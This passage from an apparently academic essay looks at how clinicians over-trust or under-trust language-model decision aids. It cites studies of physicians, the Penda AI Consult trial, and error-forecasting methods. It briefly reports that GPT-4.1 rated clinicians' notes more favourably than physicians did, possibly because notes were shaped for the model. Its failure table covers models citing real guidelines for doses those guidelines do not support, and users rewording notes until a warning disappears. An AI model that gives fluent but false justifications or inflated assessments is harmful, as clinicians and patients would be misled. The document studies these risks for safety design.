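Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both errors more clearly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources. They rejected correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong, and gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. Both rates are about 35%, but rejecting correct advice was much more common because the model was usually right.

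The imbalance grows as models improve. Suppose clinicians are right 70% of the time on their own, their errors are unrelated to the model's, and they make the wrong choice in 35% of both kinds of disagreement. In 1,000 cases, the numbers would be:

| Model's accuracy | Errors from rejecting correct advice | Errors from accepting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 | 49 |
| 95% | 100 | 12 |

A designer who tries to reduce only automation bias could therefore do more harm than good by making clinicians suspicious of an accurate model. Still, a regulator may reasonably worry more about clinicians accepting wrong advice than about them rejecting correct advice, even when the former is rarer. A clinician who accepts wrong advice makes a mistake that the aid caused, whereas rejecting correct advice leaves the clinician no worse off than without the aid.

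### Forecasting errors with current AI systems

Analysts are adapting older methods to these systems. The Penda trial's paper cites a 2024 bowtie analysis of automation bias in healthcare by Abdelwanis and colleagues. A bowtie diagram has a hazard in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. It can help a hospital plan safeguards, but the diagram alone is not evidence of what users will do.

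*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a more detailed procedure. The analyst diagrams what the person and the machine each do and marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks whether the output could be inaccurate or biased, vary for the same input, change sharply after a small input change, misstate its uncertainty, or fail in unfamiliar conditions, and whether the person might use it in a way the designer did not intend. The analyst then traces the causes and effects of each possible failure.

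Their example is an AI system that recommends where to fit an unplanned landing into a runway schedule. They predict that when the controller reads the recommendation, the sequence might keep changing, or the controller might not understand it in time. After several confusing recommendations, the controller might ignore the system or follow it without understanding it.

Larwood and colleagues analysed a hypothetical system, so they had no observed use to compare with these predictions. The unstable advice is at least realistic, since one Penda clinician complained that AI Consult "keeps on changing the approach of management". The forecast about the controller is harder to test because it allows for both too much and too little reliance. Almost any behaviour would fit it unless the analyst also says which is more likely.

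A language model could also fill in such tables itself. Xiao and colleagues discuss using AI in human reliability analysis and call for rigorous validation. The Penda study provides some related evidence. Korom and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, as well as physicians, to rate the clinicians' notes. The model agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other, but its ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (22%, compared with 13% from the physicians' ratings). The researchers suggest that AI Consult may have led clinicians to write notes that language models rate highly.

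Recognising an error in finished notes is much easier than predicting one. A blind test of prediction would need an unreleased product, because a model's training data might include reports of an older product's errors.

### What older error lists leave out

Language models can fail in ways that people had little reason to consider when they wrote the older error lists. The table adds three rows to the analysis of the invented kidney alert for the case where a language model writes the advice.

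| New feature | Failure | Possible user error | Test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but false reasons | Software cites a real guideline for a dose that the guideline does not support | Doctor skims the guideline and gives up a correct lower dose | Include wrong doses with convincing citations |
| Advice that varies with wording | "Poor kidney function" brings a warning, but the equivalent blood result does not | Doctor rewords the note until the warning disappears, or takes its absence as approval | Enter each case in several wordings |
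| A model updated after the analysis | New version no longer warns about a drug that the old one caught | Doctor relies on a warning that no longer comes | Repeat the same cases with every new version |

The evidence for the first row is mixed. In the dermatology study, physicians kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to see support in a source.

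Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested language-model explanations with 101 radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, similar to the rate with little or no explanation. When the model listed five possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, they followed that choice 63–80% of the time. The comparison is rough because the model made different mistakes in each format, but it is a good reason not to assume that longer explanations always make users more likely to follow wrong advice.

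The third row matters because the model is easy to update. Penda built AI Consult so that the model could be replaced without redesigning the rest of the software. Agweyu and colleagues caution that their trial's results apply to a particular version. Clinicians may have learned when to trust one version, and those habits could be wrong for the next, even if it is better on average.

The machine's failures are new, but the older taxonomies largely cover the doctors' errors. A doctor who gives up a correct dose makes a commission error, one who takes silence as approval makes an omission error, and one who rewords a note to get past a warning may be committing what Reason calls a violation. The problems at Penda also fit familiar categories.

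But a category that describes an error afterwards may not help an analyst foresee it. An analyst who expects commission errors might write "doctor accepts the dose without checking" and propose a reminder to read the source. The dermatology physicians had already looked at the sources, and 15 of the 23 who saw support for a wrong answer still abandoned a correct answer.
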